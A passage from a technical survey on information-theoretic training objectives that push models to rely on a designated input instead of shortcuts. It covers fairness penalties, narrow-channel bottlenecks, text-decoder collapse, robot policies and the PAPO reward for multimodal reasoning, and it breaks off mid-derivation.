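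*Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues, 2020) instead minimizes a MINE estimate of I(T;B), with 80 critic steps for each network step. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The confusion loss (Alvi and colleagues, 2018) trains the network so that a classifier's predictions of B are uncertain.

| Training | σ = 0.020 | σ = 0.030 | σ = 0.040 | σ = 0.050 |
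|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 47.6 | 66.4 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Confusion loss | 67.6 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 91.7 |
| Adversarial critic | 81.8 | 91.1 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| MINE penalty | 86.4 | 95.9 | 97.5 | 98.2 |

All three penalties helped most where the bias was strongest. MINE's advantage over the adversarial critic is less certain there, because MINE's accuracy at σ = 0.020 varied by about 5 points between runs, and Kim and colleagues did not report how much theirs varied.

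The MINE penalty's advantage over the adversarial critic disappeared on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognize gender without relying on age. In one training set the women were under 30 and the men over 40, and in another the ages were reversed. Models trained on the first set and tested on the second scored 68.4% with the MINE penalty and 68.0% with the adversarial critic. With the sets swapped, the scores were 63.1% and 64.2%. Ragonesi and colleagues suggest that age and gender are harder to separate than colour and shape.

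Their objective is also an adversarial game, though with a different loss, because it is the minimum over networks of a maximum over critics. They argue, however, that their critic, unlike an adversary, does not compete with the network and can therefore train to convergence before every step. To depend less on a well-trained critic, *INFOFAIR* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) adds a separate estimate of the critic's error, which is the part of the mutual information that the Barber–Agakov bound misses.

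Ragonesi and colleagues' more useful contribution is a way to choose β when the validation data have the same bias as the training data. They take the largest β at which the network still fits the labels and the estimate of I(T;B) still falls, so the choice is only as reliable as that estimate.

### The cost of independence

If B and Y are correlated, a representation cannot be both independent of B and fully informative about Y. The chain rule gives

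I(T;B) ≥ I(T;Y) − H(Y|B).

Suppose ten digits are equally common and knowing the colour narrows the possibilities to two. A representation that identifies every training digit must then contain at least ln 10 − ln 2 ≈ 1.61 nats of information about colour, even if the network uses only shape. Reducing I(T;B) to zero would destroy digit recognition, so the good results above depend on not reducing it that far.

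Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, derive a minimum error for classifiers that give two groups the same positive rate. Suppose a fraction a of one group and b of the other have positive labels, and the classifier labels a fraction q of each group positive. It must misclassify at least |a − q| of the first group and |b − q| of the second, so the two error rates add up to at least |a − b|. In the Adult data, about 31% of men and 11% of women earn over $50,000. Even a classifier given everyone's true income would have to misclassify about 6.5% of everyone in the data to equalize the positive rates.

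Penalizing I(T;B|Y) avoids this problem because T can still carry any information about B that follows from the label Y. Suppose Y and B are balanced binary variables that agree 90% of the time, and the designated input D fully determines Y. The table compares three classifiers, with information in bits. "New data" means data in which B is unrelated to Y.

| Output | Information about B | Information about B given Y | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, new data |
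|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y, read from D | 0.53 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 1 | 0.47 | 90% | 50% |
| A mixture, made independent of B | 0 | 0.08 | 60% | 78% |

The classifier in the last row is the most accurate one for which T is independent of B. It uses both Y and B, and misclassifies some inputs to cancel the correlation between them. So a penalty on I(T;B) with a large enough weight would make the model use the attribute it was meant to ignore. The conditional penalty is zero for the first classifier, which is the one the designers want.

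Song and colleagues estimate I(T;B|Y) by training a separate critic for each label or giving the critic the label as an input. This quantity cannot exceed H(B|Y), which is 0.47 bits in this example, 0.08 bits if B and Y agree 99% of the time, and zero if they always agree. The conditional penalty therefore approaches zero as the shortcut becomes perfect. H(D|R) limits a reward for I(O;D|R) in the same way.

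The right target also depends on whether the labels are reliable. I(T;B|Y) suits the coloured digits because their labels are not in dispute. If Y records past hiring decisions that were discriminatory, conditioning on Y would preserve the discrimination, so a designer might choose independence despite its drawbacks.

### What a new classifier can recover

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on tweets while an adversary tried to recover the writer's traits, such as race, gender and age. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance, but a new classifier trained on the frozen network's representations recovered the traits substantially better than chance. When two groups are the same size, even a classifier that predicts group membership with 60% accuracy has positive rates that differ by 20 percentage points between the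 groups.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, made this test much stricter. They trained eight methods on six datasets at eleven strengths of the fairness penalty. For each representation, they used an automated search to find the type of classifier and the settings that best recovered B. The project took about 335,000 model fits.

In methods where T was noisy or restricted to a few discrete values, recovery fell to about chance at the higher penalties. It stayed well above chance at many or all settings in methods where T was an exact continuous function of the record, including the adversarial approach.

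Cerrato and colleagues explain the result with a theorem. If every layer of a network is a one-to-one function, different records always get different representations, so T holds exactly as much information about B as the record does. They apply the theorem to any network with an activation function such as the sigmoid, even where a layer has fewer neurons than inputs. This claim is too broad, because a layer whose weights are all zero erases everything. But on a finite dataset, almost any other weights keep distinct records distinct. Training can push the two groups' representations so close together that a weak critic may fail to separate them, but the information about B is still in T, where a better critic could find it.

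Their results also show that a model can make fair decisions from a representation that still reveals the protected attribute. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending with ethnicity as B, the adversarial method gave roughly equal positive rates across ethnic groups, although new classifiers could still recover ethnicity from the representation T. They suggest that when B and Y are correlated, a weak final classifier makes roughly equal decisions simply because it predicts little.

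How much this matters depends on who receives T. A company that uses T only for its own decisions can test those decisions directly, but one that shares T needs the information removed from it. The noisy encoder of Song and colleagues and the binary codes of Gitiaux and Rangwala then have an advantage over an exact continuous representation, although they too have been tested only against particular trained classifiers.

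*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) considers the more ambitious goal of a representation that is useful for one task and reveals nothing else about a person. It proves that, under realistic assumptions about the data, a representation that is highly useful for its task must allow someone to infer some attribute other than the task label. For example, if T helps to predict loan repayment by separating steady earners from irregular ones, it reveals something about the earnings of two people who both repaid. The theorem does not rule out removing one attribute named in advance, but it means that a low I(T;B) for sex is no evidence that T reveals nothing about health, religion or any other attribute the engineers did not list.

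### Combined and continuous attributes

Penalizing information about each protected attribute separately can still leave information about their combination. Suppose an employer accepts only the men of one ethnic group and the women of another. If the four combinations are equally common, men and women have the same acceptance rate, and so do the two ethnic groups. The decision is the exclusive-or of the two attributes, so it carries no information about either one alone but 1 bit about the pair. Kang and colleagues therefore treat all the protected attributes as one variable and penalize the output's mutual information with it. If that information is zero, the output also carries no information about any attribute or subset of them. However, each combination is a smaller group, so the same value of I(T;B) gives a weaker guarantee for it.

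Most methods need groups, so for a numeric attribute such as age, engineers divide people into, say, those under and over 40. A representation can then pass every test based on those groups while still revealing who is 25 and who is 39. Narrower bands each hold fewer people, and with exact ages, each value may have only one person.

Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, replace mutual information with a measure that they can estimate reliably. For each value b, it takes the function v, from a chosen family V, whose average differs most between people with that value and the whole population. It then averages these differences over the population:

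E_b [ max over v in V of | E[v(T) | B = b] − E[v(T)] | ].

If a later predictor belongs to V, its mean prediction at a given age differs from its overall mean by at most this amount, on average across ages. If the predictor is outside V but some v in V always comes within κ of it, the limit rises by 2κ.

To estimate the average at age 40, the estimator weights people near 40 heavily and others lightly. The same weighting would not work with KL divergence, because the divergence computed on the weighted sample depends only on the weights. The weights come from the ages, so the divergence would be the same whatever T contained. The estimator's error shrinks as the dataset grows, at a rate that does not depend on the number of dimensions of T.

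They tested the method on the Adult dataset with age as B, and on US communities with the proportion of Black residents as B and the crime rate as Y. It balanced accuracy and fairness better than an adversarial method and methods that split B into two groups. With a related method, adding groups stopped helping after ten groups on Adult and three on the crime data. Kong and colleagues chose a family of smooth functions that makes the maximum easy to compute, and they acknowledge that the guarantee may not cover a less smooth predictor.

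### Shortcuts that nobody has labelled

Every penalty on I(T;B) requires training examples with B recorded. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested penalties for cases where engineers know some genuine causes of Y but cannot distinguish the remaining causes from shortcuts. These penalties act on a model's feature weights and do not involve mutual information, but the results show how much labels for B help.

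In simulated data with a linear model, all four penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with the known causes. Three of them failed when it was correlated with unknown causes or was a noisy copy of the label. One of the three, L1, penalizes the total size of the weights and can even strengthen a shortcut. If the shortcut equals the sum of two genuine causes, a single weight on it replaces two weights on them. The penalty that succeeded relies on an estimate of how strongly each feature affects Y. The researchers had set this estimate to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so they had in effect identified the shortcut in advance.

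Strong penalties also removed useful information. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words served as the shortcut, a penalty strong enough to reduce reliance on those words also made predictions worse. On a version of the coloured digits that reverses the link between colour and label at test time, the right penalty strength raised the AUC (where chance is 0.5) by nearly 0.9. However, the features for that experiment came partly from a model trained on unbiased data, and an engineer with only biased data would not have such a model. Hong and colleagues recommend more varied data when regularization alone is not enough.

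### Removing B does not make the model use D

Neither I(T;B) nor I(T;B|Y) contains the designated input. Both are zero when the representation T is the same for every example. The task loss rules out that solution, but not one that relies on another shortcut.

Suppose D is the shape of a digit, which fully determines a binary label Y. Colour B and stroke thickness each agree with Y 90% of the time, with independent errors. A model that uses only shape has a task loss of 0 bits and holds 0.53 bits about colour, because colour is correlated with Y. A model that uses only thickness has a task loss of 0.47 bits but holds only 0.32 bits about colour, because thickness sometimes disagrees with Y. With the penalty β I(T;B), the total loss is 0.53β for shape and 0.47 + 0.32β for thickness, so training favours thickness when β is above about 2.2.

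The conditional penalty neither creates nor corrects this preference, because I(T;B|Y) is zero for both models. If thickness agreed with Y in every training example, the two models would have the same total loss at any β. New classifiers would detect no colour information beyond what the label implies, and a swap test on colour would show no effect. Only changing the shape while holding the thickness fixed would reveal that the model never used shape.

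## Limiting what the other inputs can supply

A penalty on one nuisance attribute leaves the model free to use every other shortcut. Limiting the total information that the competing input can send to the output restricts every shortcut in that input, including unnoticed ones. If R can supply only a few bits and the task needs more, the model must get the rest from D.

### Why a narrow channel makes D necessary

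Suppose a network computes T from R alone, then computes the output O from T and D, and a limit keeps I(T;R) at or below C bits.

1. If the model does not use D, it computes O from T alone, so O holds no more information about the label Y than T does.
2. T comes only from R, so by the data processing inequality I(T;Y) ≤ I(T;R) ≤ C.
3. A model whose output holds more than C bits about Y must therefore use D.

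For example, if the label is one of ten equally common classes and C is 1 bit, a model that is always right gets at least 2.3 bits from D.

When R determines D, a limit on R can favour a model that reads D over one that infers D from R, which a reward for I(O;D|R) cannot do. The model that infers D has to pass the result through T, and this uses bits that reading D directly does not.

In practice, the limit is usually a penalty of β for each bit of information that T keeps about R. Each bit adds β to the total loss, but a bit about the label can lower the task loss by 1 bit if only R supplies it, and doesn't lower it at all if D supplies it too. So in principle, a β between 0 and 1 makes the model take shared information from D while still using R for what D lacks.

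The argument holds only if the task requires more than C bits. A yes-or-no answer requires at most 1 bit, so a channel from R that is wide enough to carry anything useful may carry the whole answer. D must also contain the information that R can no longer supply, or accuracy falls. The limit must apply to R alone, because otherwise it also penalizes the use of D.

The requirement on D is hard to meet when the answer depends on a combination of inputs. Suppose a scene contains five objects, each independently in one of eight places, and a robot must reach for the one named in its instruction, which does not say where the object is. If the scene encoder cannot see the instruction, T has to hold all five places, which takes 15 bits. But if each training scene always comes with the same request, a model can ignore the instruction and store only the usual target's place, which takes 3 bits. Both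 models reach for the right place every time, and the penalty is 12β lower for the one that ignores D. Showing the instruction to the scene encoder would let T hold only the requested place, but then both models would have the same penalty.

### Memorizing tasks instead of learning from examples

*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) applies this idea to meta-learning, in which a model trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. D is a task's labelled examples and R is the query, a new item to label. The paper defines complete memorization as I(O;D|R) = 0, so given the query, the trained model's answer does not depend on the examples. Such a model can do well on the training tasks, even with new queries, but it fails on a new task if the right answer depends on the examples.

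Memorization can occur when a single function of the query solves all the training tasks. Researchers usually prevent this in image classification by assigning the labels at random for each task. If cats are class 2 in one task and class 5 in the next, the model needs the examples to tell which label is right. The paper calls such tasks mutually exclusive, but not all tasks are.

In the paper's pose-prediction experiment, the model sees a picture of an object and must predict how far the object is turned from a reference position. Each object has its own reference position, which the model can infer from the examples. With only 50 training objects, the model can memorize every reference position, recognize the object in the picture and ignore the examples. It then cannot find the reference position of a new object.

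The paper proposes two penalties. One limits the activations by applying the variational bottleneck loss to the query. This can fail when the label has few bits, because the network can work out a memorized answer before the bottleneck and pass only that answer through. With 20 classes, the answer takes at most 4.3 bits. Comparing the query with the examples may require a much longer description of the query's appearance, so a penalty strict enough to block the answer would also block the description.

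The other penalty limits how much the weights can store about the training tasks. Let W be the weights that take no part in adapting to the examples. Training learns a mean and a standard deviation for each of these weights, draws its value at random, and minimizes

L = L_task + β KL( p(w) ‖ m(w) ),

where m(w) is a standard Gaussian. On average, the KL divergence is an upper bound on the information that W holds about the training tasks. Memorizing reference positions takes more storage with every added object, whereas one procedure for comparing a query with examples works for all of them.

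The paper tested the weight penalty with two meta-learning methods. MAML adjusts a shared set of weights with a few gradient steps on the examples, and a conditional neural process (CNP) condenses the examples into a summary that its predictor uses. On new objects, the penalty reduced the mean squared error from 5.39 to 2.26 for MAML and from 8.48 to 2.89 for CNP. Regularizing all the weights with two standard methods left errors of 6.86 and 7.73, so most of the benefit came from choosing which weights to penalize.

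A classification experiment with fixed labels gives more direct evidence about the mechanism. The ordinary model was right 99.2% of the time on its training tasks before adapting to any examples, so it did not need the examples. With the penalty, accuracy before adaptation was 5%, which is chance for 20 classes.

Language models can similarly learn from examples in the prompt or recall what their weights store. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) describes several studies of the competition between the two, which found that the training data's distribution affects how the model behaves.

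### Text decoders that ignore their code

A text autoencoder compresses a sentence into a code, a short list of numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the sentence from the code one word at a time. The decoder also sees the previous words, which are often enough to predict the next one. Here D is the code and R is the previous words. For a sentence x, a variational autoencoder minimizes

L = E[ −log p(x|d) ] + E[ KL( p(d|x) ‖ m(d) ) ].

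The bottleneck here limits D, the input the designers want the decoder to use, but not the previous words. This usually leads to posterior collapse, in which the code is drawn from the same noise distribution for every sentence and the decoder acts as an ordinary language model.

Better optimization may not make the model use the code. *InfoVAE* (Zhao, Song and Ermon, 2017) shows that ignoring the code can be a global optimum. The total loss cannot fall below the entropy of the data, and a flexible enough decoder can reach that minimum without the code. Each nat the code removes from the decoder's loss adds at least one nat to the penalty.

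Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues used two remedies in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015). They started the weight of the KL term at zero and gradually raised it to 1, so the model could begin by storing information with little penalty. They also weakened the decoder by replacing some of the previous words with a generic "unknown" token during training. In the extreme case, the decoder saw no previous words. The table gives their test losses on newspaper text, in nats per sentence.

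| Previous words | Loss without a code | Loss with a code | KL term, included in the loss with a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Hidden | 135 | 125 | 15 |

Hiding all the previous words made the decoder use the code, which lowered the loss by 10 nats compared with a decoder that had neither the words nor the code. But the loss was still 24 nats higher than with the words visible, and the generated sentences were worse. For later experiments, Bowman and colleagues hid only 75% of the words.

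A more selective limit harms the model's fit less. In *Learning to Drop Out*, Miladinović, Shridhar and colleagues (2022) prove that random word dropout removes information that the previous words supply about the next one. They then train an adversary to choose which words to drop. On one dataset, this raised the information in the code from 3.1 to 13.6 nats with almost no loss of fit.

Zhao and colleagues leave the decoder alone and change the price of information in the code. The KL term in the ordinary loss equals I(D;X) + KL(p(d)‖m(d)), where X is the original data, so their loss can weight the two parts separately:

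L = E[ −log p(x|d) ] + (1 − α) I(D;X) + λ KL( p(d) ‖ m(d) ).

The ordinary loss has α = 0 and λ = 1. For flexible decoders, Zhao and colleagues recommend α = 1, which removes the penalty on information in the code, so a decoder that uses this information lowers the loss. With α above 1, the loss would reward information in the code even if the decoder didn't use it.

The last term of this objective, which compares the distribution of all codes with m(d), is hard to compute, so Zhao and colleagues replace it with a different measure of distance that they can estimate from samples. When the data are continuous and α is above zero, the objective has no optimum, because the model can always improve it by storing finer detail. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by keeping some noise in the encoder.

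They tested the method on handwritten digits with a decoder that draws one pixel at a time. After ordinary training, a classifier given the code could do no better than guess the digit. With α = 1, the code was informative and the fit was slightly better, with a loss of 80.76 compared with 82.75. So the reward avoided the worse fit that Bowman and colleagues saw, but they did not test it on text.

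### Why compressing every input is different

A bottleneck on the whole input makes the model discard the information that takes the most bits relative to how much it helps, which may be the information from D. Suppose D is an image and R is one of 20 equally common yes-or-no questions about it. The usual answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, and it is right 90% of the time, independently for each question. The image encoder does not see the question, so it needs 9.4 bits to store all 20 answers. Identifying the question takes another 4.3 bits. A model that always gives the usual answer needs only 1 bit from the question and nothing from the image, and its task loss is 0.47 bits.

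If the penalty applies to both inputs, the total loss is 13.7β for the model that uses the image and 0.47 + β for the one that guesses, so training favours guessing once β exceeds about 0.04. If the penalty applies only to the question, the losses are 4.3β and 0.47 + β, so training favours using the image until β reaches about 0.14.

*Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands* (Hsu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares the two kinds of bottleneck on six simulated robot tasks. D is the view from a camera on the robot's hand, and R is the view from a fixed camera that shows the whole scene. In testing, the objects started in positions outside the training range.

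| Cameras | Bottleneck | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Hand only | none | 69.6% |
| Fixed only | none | 55.6% |
| Both | none | 67.4% |
| Both | fixed camera only | 84.4% |
| Both | both cameras | 51.8% |

Compressing only the fixed camera's view raised success by 17 percentage points, while compressing both views lowered it by almost 16. An ordinary penalty on the size of the fixed camera's representation gave a success rate of only 70.3%. Removing the fixed camera would not work for every task, because in two of them the hand camera cannot see the target at the start.

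These results are somewhat optimistic because Hsu and colleagues chose β using a sample of the test positions, whereas engineers often do not know how conditions will change after training. However, the model with both views compressed had the same advantage and still did worst.

Simplicity penalties on a whole network face a similar problem. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of the model and the data. Its theory predicts that a network keeps a simple shortcut until it has enough data for a more complex feature to justify its longer description. Penalizing complexity more heavily would then delay the switch to the complex feature. The theory also predicts the opposite problem, where the complex features are the unreliable ones and limiting the data helps.

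### Setting the limit in practice

Voice conversion uses a narrow channel to make one person's speech sound like another's. D is a recording of the target voice, and R is the source speech, which supplies the words and intonation but also contains the source speaker's voice. *AUTOVC* (2019) introduced a bottleneck to limit what R supplies. Making it too narrow degraded the reconstructed speech, while making it too wide let a classifier identify the source speaker from the code. *VaSAB* (2023) adds that the best width depends on the data, and that different types of voice need different widths.

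*ProsoCodec* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) converts the source speech into tokens at a fixed rate of 12.5 per second. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so each token holds at most 12 bits and the channel carries at most 150 bits per second. This limit is exact and requires no critic or estimate of mutual information. The decoder receives a transcript of the source speech separately.

| Bits per second | Similarity to target voice | Similarity to source voice | Word errors | Pitch error |
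|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 4.5% | 0.36 |
| 150 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 4.7% | 0.38 |
| 75 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 6.2% | 0.41 |

A narrower channel made the output sound more like the target but lost some of the words and intonation. Choi and colleagues chose 150 bits per second. At that setting, their system beat six others on automatic measures of voice similarity, though listeners rated one of the six about as highly. They also removed the system's components one after another. When they finally removed the transcript, word errors rose from 6.8% to 86.6%, because the narrow channel could not carry the words and no other input supplied them.

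The strictest limit is zero bits, which means removing the other input entirely. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) removes a robot's readings of its own position, which policies can use to replay their training movements. Average success on real robots rose from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions. This worked because two wide-angle cameras showed everything the task required and the robot's movements were specified relative to its hand.

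A gentler approach is to slow learning from R. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) adjusts the training updates for the weights that process the robot's own position. The loss fell more slowly at first but ended lower. *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* (2025) slows learning from the dominant input once its information becomes redundant. Neither method caps the information that R can eventually supply, so the proof for a narrow channel does not apply to them.

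Engineers can also make R less informative by changing the data. In *PerturBot* (2026), one shortcut arises because the target object fills the view of the robot's wrist camera whenever the operator reaches for it. The policy may then reach for any object close to the camera. The remedy is to add decoy objects away from the robot's path. The view then identifies the target less reliably, but the correct movement stays the same, so the existing demonstrations are still valid labels. More demonstrations of the original kind would preserve the shortcut.

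*SynIB* (2026) tests a bottleneck on a task that requires both inputs. The label is the exclusive-or of one bit from each, but one input also contains a shortcut that predicts the label only in training. As the shortcut became stronger, an ordinary model's accuracy fell to chance. The bottleneck reached 87% accuracy when it masked features at random and 89% when it learned which to mask, compared with 91% when the researchers specified them.

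Limiting the other inputs does not determine which part of the designated input the model will use. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review of multimodal learning, describes sarcasm detectors that rely on canned laughter. If the soundtrack is the designated input, limiting the picture and transcript would only increase that reliance.

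## Rewarding the difference an image or an instruction makes

Engineers can also reward dependence on the designated input D instead of limiting the competing input R, usually by running the model with and without D and rewarding the difference between its predictions. PAPO (2025) uses this idea for images, and LangForce (2026) attempts something similar for robot instructions. Both methods raised accuracy, but too much weight on PAPO's reward made models collapse.

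### Early versions for questions about images

By 2018, researchers had built a test, VQA-CP, for models that guess from the question, for example by answering "tennis" to most questions about sport. In VQA-CP, the usual answers to each type of question change between the training and test data. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, tried to prevent the guessing with two training terms. D is the image and R is the question. For the first term, a small network learns to predict the answer from the model's representation of the question, while the representation learns to make that network fail. The second term, the difference of entropies, rewards the model for being more certain of its answer than the question-only network is:

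E[ H(q(o|r)) − H(p(o|d,r)) ],

where p is the model's prediction and q is the question-only network's. The idea is that a model may reasonably expect a blue sky before it sees the picture, but the picture should make it more certain.

This difference of entropies resembles I(O;D|R), but Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that it is not a proper estimate, because nothing forces q to equal the average of p over images. Suppose the question-only network gives "yes" and "no" 50% each, and the main model answers "yes" with 99% confidence whatever the picture shows. The difference of entropies is 0.92 bits, but I(O;D|R) is zero. They let this term change only the question representation, because they had seen that the other layers could otherwise make their outputs arbitrarily sharp and overfit.

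The two terms worked much better together than separately. On the second version of VQA-CP, an older model's accuracy rose from 25.0% to 27.2% with the adversary, 25.8% with the difference of entropies and 33.3% with both. A stronger model gained only 1.4 points from both terms. Its accuracy rose by 23 points on yes-or-no questions but fell by almost 11 on questions with more varied answers.

*Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019) reports the same pattern for the adversary without the entropy term. On the first version of VQA-CP, test accuracy rose from 37.9% to 45.7%, but accuracy on held-out questions that resembled the training data fell from 65.8% to 46.9%. Yes-or-no accuracy rose from 42.6% to 77.6%, while accuracy on questions with varied answers fell from 42.7% to 27.0%. When asked what animal was in a picture, the model answered "beach",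 which suggests that it had lost part of the question's meaning along with the bias. The adversary also made training unstable, though introducing it gradually helped on the second version of the dataset.

VQA-CP can also exaggerate the benefit. "No" was the right answer to about 90% of training questions that began "Is there a", and the test data reversed this pattern. A model that always gave the answer that was rarer in training would score well on these questions without using the image.

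In 2020, Gat and colleagues proposed a term that needs no question-only network. They add random noise to an input and measure how much the prediction changes. If f is a non-negative measure of that change, its functional entropy is

Ent(f) = E[f ln f] − E[f] ln E[f],

which is zero only if f is the same for all noise. Because functional entropy is hard to compute, they instead maximize a quantity based on the slope of f, the functional Fisher information. For standard Gaussian noise, the log-Sobolev inequality states that

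Ent(f) ≤ ½ E[ |∇f|² / f ].

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the functional entropy, so raising it does not guarantee that the functional entropy rises. For example, if x is the noise and f is 1 + 0.1 sin(100x), the functional entropy is about 0.0025 nats and the bound is about 25. On the other hand, noise creates inputs that are not in the data, so H(D|R) does not limit this term, although it does limit a reward for I(O;D|R).

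### PAPO: comparing real and masked images

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models that reason about images. Their method, PAPO, builds on GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes responses with above-average scores more likely. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the model read the diagram or guessed what it shows. Wang, Guo and colleagues examined 200 errors by a model trained this way and attributed 67% to misreading the image.

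PAPO adds a reward for predicting the response differently when part of the image is missing:

γ KL( π(o|d,r) ‖ π(o|d′,r) ).

Here π is the model, r is the question, d is the real image, d′ is a masked copy and γ is the weight. The method makes the copy by dividing the image into small squares and blacking out each one with a probability of 60%. The model writes its response with the real image, and a second pass calculates how likely the same response is with the masked copy. If it is just as likely, the model probably based it on the question. The second pass and its gradient lengthened each training step by 19% for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 42% for one with 7 billion.

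On benchmarks that depend heavily on the image, the 3B model's relative gain over GRPO was largest, at 4.5%, with 60% of the image masked. The gain was 2.3% with 40% masked, 2.7% with 80% and 2.3% with the whole image masked. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparison with a completely black image teaches the model to attend to the picture regardless of its content. Random masking worked better than hiding the most prominent objects. They say this is because hiding whole objects encourages the model to attend to every object instead of the relevant ones.

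The average relative gains reported for PAPO range from 4.4% to 17.5%. Many of these comparisons changed two things at once, because the PAPO runs also included an entropy penalty to keep training stable. The table gives average accuracy in percent. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, drops the usual reference penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point.

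| Model and training method | Baseline | With PAPO | Runs with an entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 | neither |
| 3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 | neither |
| 7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | PAPO only |
| 3B, GRPO without the reference penalty | 50.2 | 53.2 | PAPO only |
| 7B, GRPO without the reference penalty | 61.3 | 61.5 | PAPO only |
| 3B, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 | PAPO only |
| 7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 | PAPO only |
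| 7B, DAPO with an entropy penalty | 62.3 | 63.2 | both |

The gain of 17.5% comes from the 7B DAPO comparison, whose baseline had collapsed late in training. An entropy penalty alone brought that baseline to 62.3%, which leaves PAPO ahead by less than one point. The cleanest evidence for the image term is in the first two rows, with gains of 2.0 and 2.5 points.

The gains were also uneven across tasks. With GRPO, about three-fifths of the 7B model's improvement came from one object-counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. This gain is still useful because the answer to a counting question can seldom be inferred from the question alone. PAPO also did little harm when the image was irrelevant. On text questions accompanied by images of random noise, the 3B model scored 1.4 points higher with PAPO than with GRPO, and the 7B model scored 0.2 points lower.

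### How PAPO's reward led to collapse

Too much weight on the image term sharply reduced accuracy. For the 3B model, raising the weight γ from 0.005 to 0.02 improved average accuracy from 48.6% to 49.9%, but at 0.04 it fell to 34.4%, below the 47.9% of ordinary GRPO. Accuracy fell most on the benchmarks that depend less on the image, from 51.9% to 31.2%. Training at this weight still failed when the entropy penalties were added.

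The 7B model collapsed at a weight of 0.02, which the 3B model tolerated. Masking the whole image made the collapse happen sooner. Collapsed models often began a response sensibly and then drifted into irrelevant words and numbers. A language model judge rated one collapsed model's responses about 18% less relevant to the question than those of a model trained with GRPO.

The KL identity from the section on training losses suggests why this can happen. Once the visible part d′ is treated as known, the identity splits the average of PAPO's term in two:

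E[ KL( π(o|d,r) ‖ π(o|d′,r) ) ] = I(O;D|R,D′) + E[ KL( p(o|d′,r) ‖ π(o|d′,r) ) ].

The first part is the information that the hidden squares add to the response. The second part is the error in the model's masked prediction, measured against p(o|d′,r), which is the average of the model's real-image predictions over all the images that could lie behind the mask. The reward increases with this error.

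Suppose a hidden label in a diagram makes the answer either 3 or 4, with equal probability, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time when it can see the label. The table shows how the reward, in bits, changes when only the masked prediction varies.

| Prediction with the masked image | Information from the label | Error in the masked prediction | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for 3, 50% for 4 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
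| 5% for each, 90% for nonsense | 0.53 | 3.32 | 3.85 |
| 0.5% for each, 99% for nonsense | 0.53 | 6.64 | 7.17 |

The reward has no upper limit, even though the label can supply at most 1 bit. Since the same weights make both predictions, training can move the model to lower rows of the table without improving its use of the image. A completely black image is also easy to recognize, so the network may more easily learn a separate, worse prediction for masked inputs. That would be consistent with the faster collapse under full masking.

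The formula that Wang and colleagues give for individual responses creates another problem. With ρ as the ratio π(o|d,r)/π(o|d′,r), they calculate the term as

ρ − ln ρ − 1.

This is zero when ρ is 1 and rises as ρ moves away from 1 in either direction. Training adjusts the probabilities of responses already sampled, so it can raise the value by making a response less likely with the masked image or less likely with the real one. Because the responses are sampled from the model with the real image, the formula estimates the intended KL divergence only if the ratio is inverted. As printed, it makes the reward for extreme ratios far too large. For a response that is 100 times more likely with the real image than with the masked one, the printed formula gives 94.4 nats and the inverted one gives 3.6.

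The observations partly support this explanation. As the collapse began, entropy rose for predictions with the masked image, as expected if those predictions were getting worse. But entropy also rose for predictions with the real image, and the responses deteriorated. Worse masked predictions cannot explain these last two changes, but a formula that rewards changes in either direction could. Higher entropy with the masked image is also ambiguous evidence, because a model that cannot see the image should be uncertain. A more direct test would compare the masked prediction with the average of the model's real-image predictions, but Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

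They also report that the term, which they call the "Implicit Perception Loss", dropped drastically during the collapse. If the name here refers to a loss that training minimizes, the divergence rose, as expected from over-optimization. But they also use the name for the divergence itself, and a drop in the divergence would be evidence against over-optimization.

They tried four remedies on the 7B model with a weight of 0.02. Three prevented the collapse: a stronger reference penalty (60.4% average accuracy), an entropy penalty on predictions with the real image (61.1%), and entropy penalties on both these and the masked predictions (61.7%). GRPO averaged 58.8%. A penalty on the masked predictions alone only delayed the collapse, which suggests that their deterioration was only part of the problem.

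The way they calculate the masked entropy complicates this conclusion. They use the log-probability, with the masked image, of a response that the model wrote with the real one. With the sign that their aim requires, the penalized quantity is

−ln π(o|d′,r) = −ln π(o|d,r) + ln ρ.

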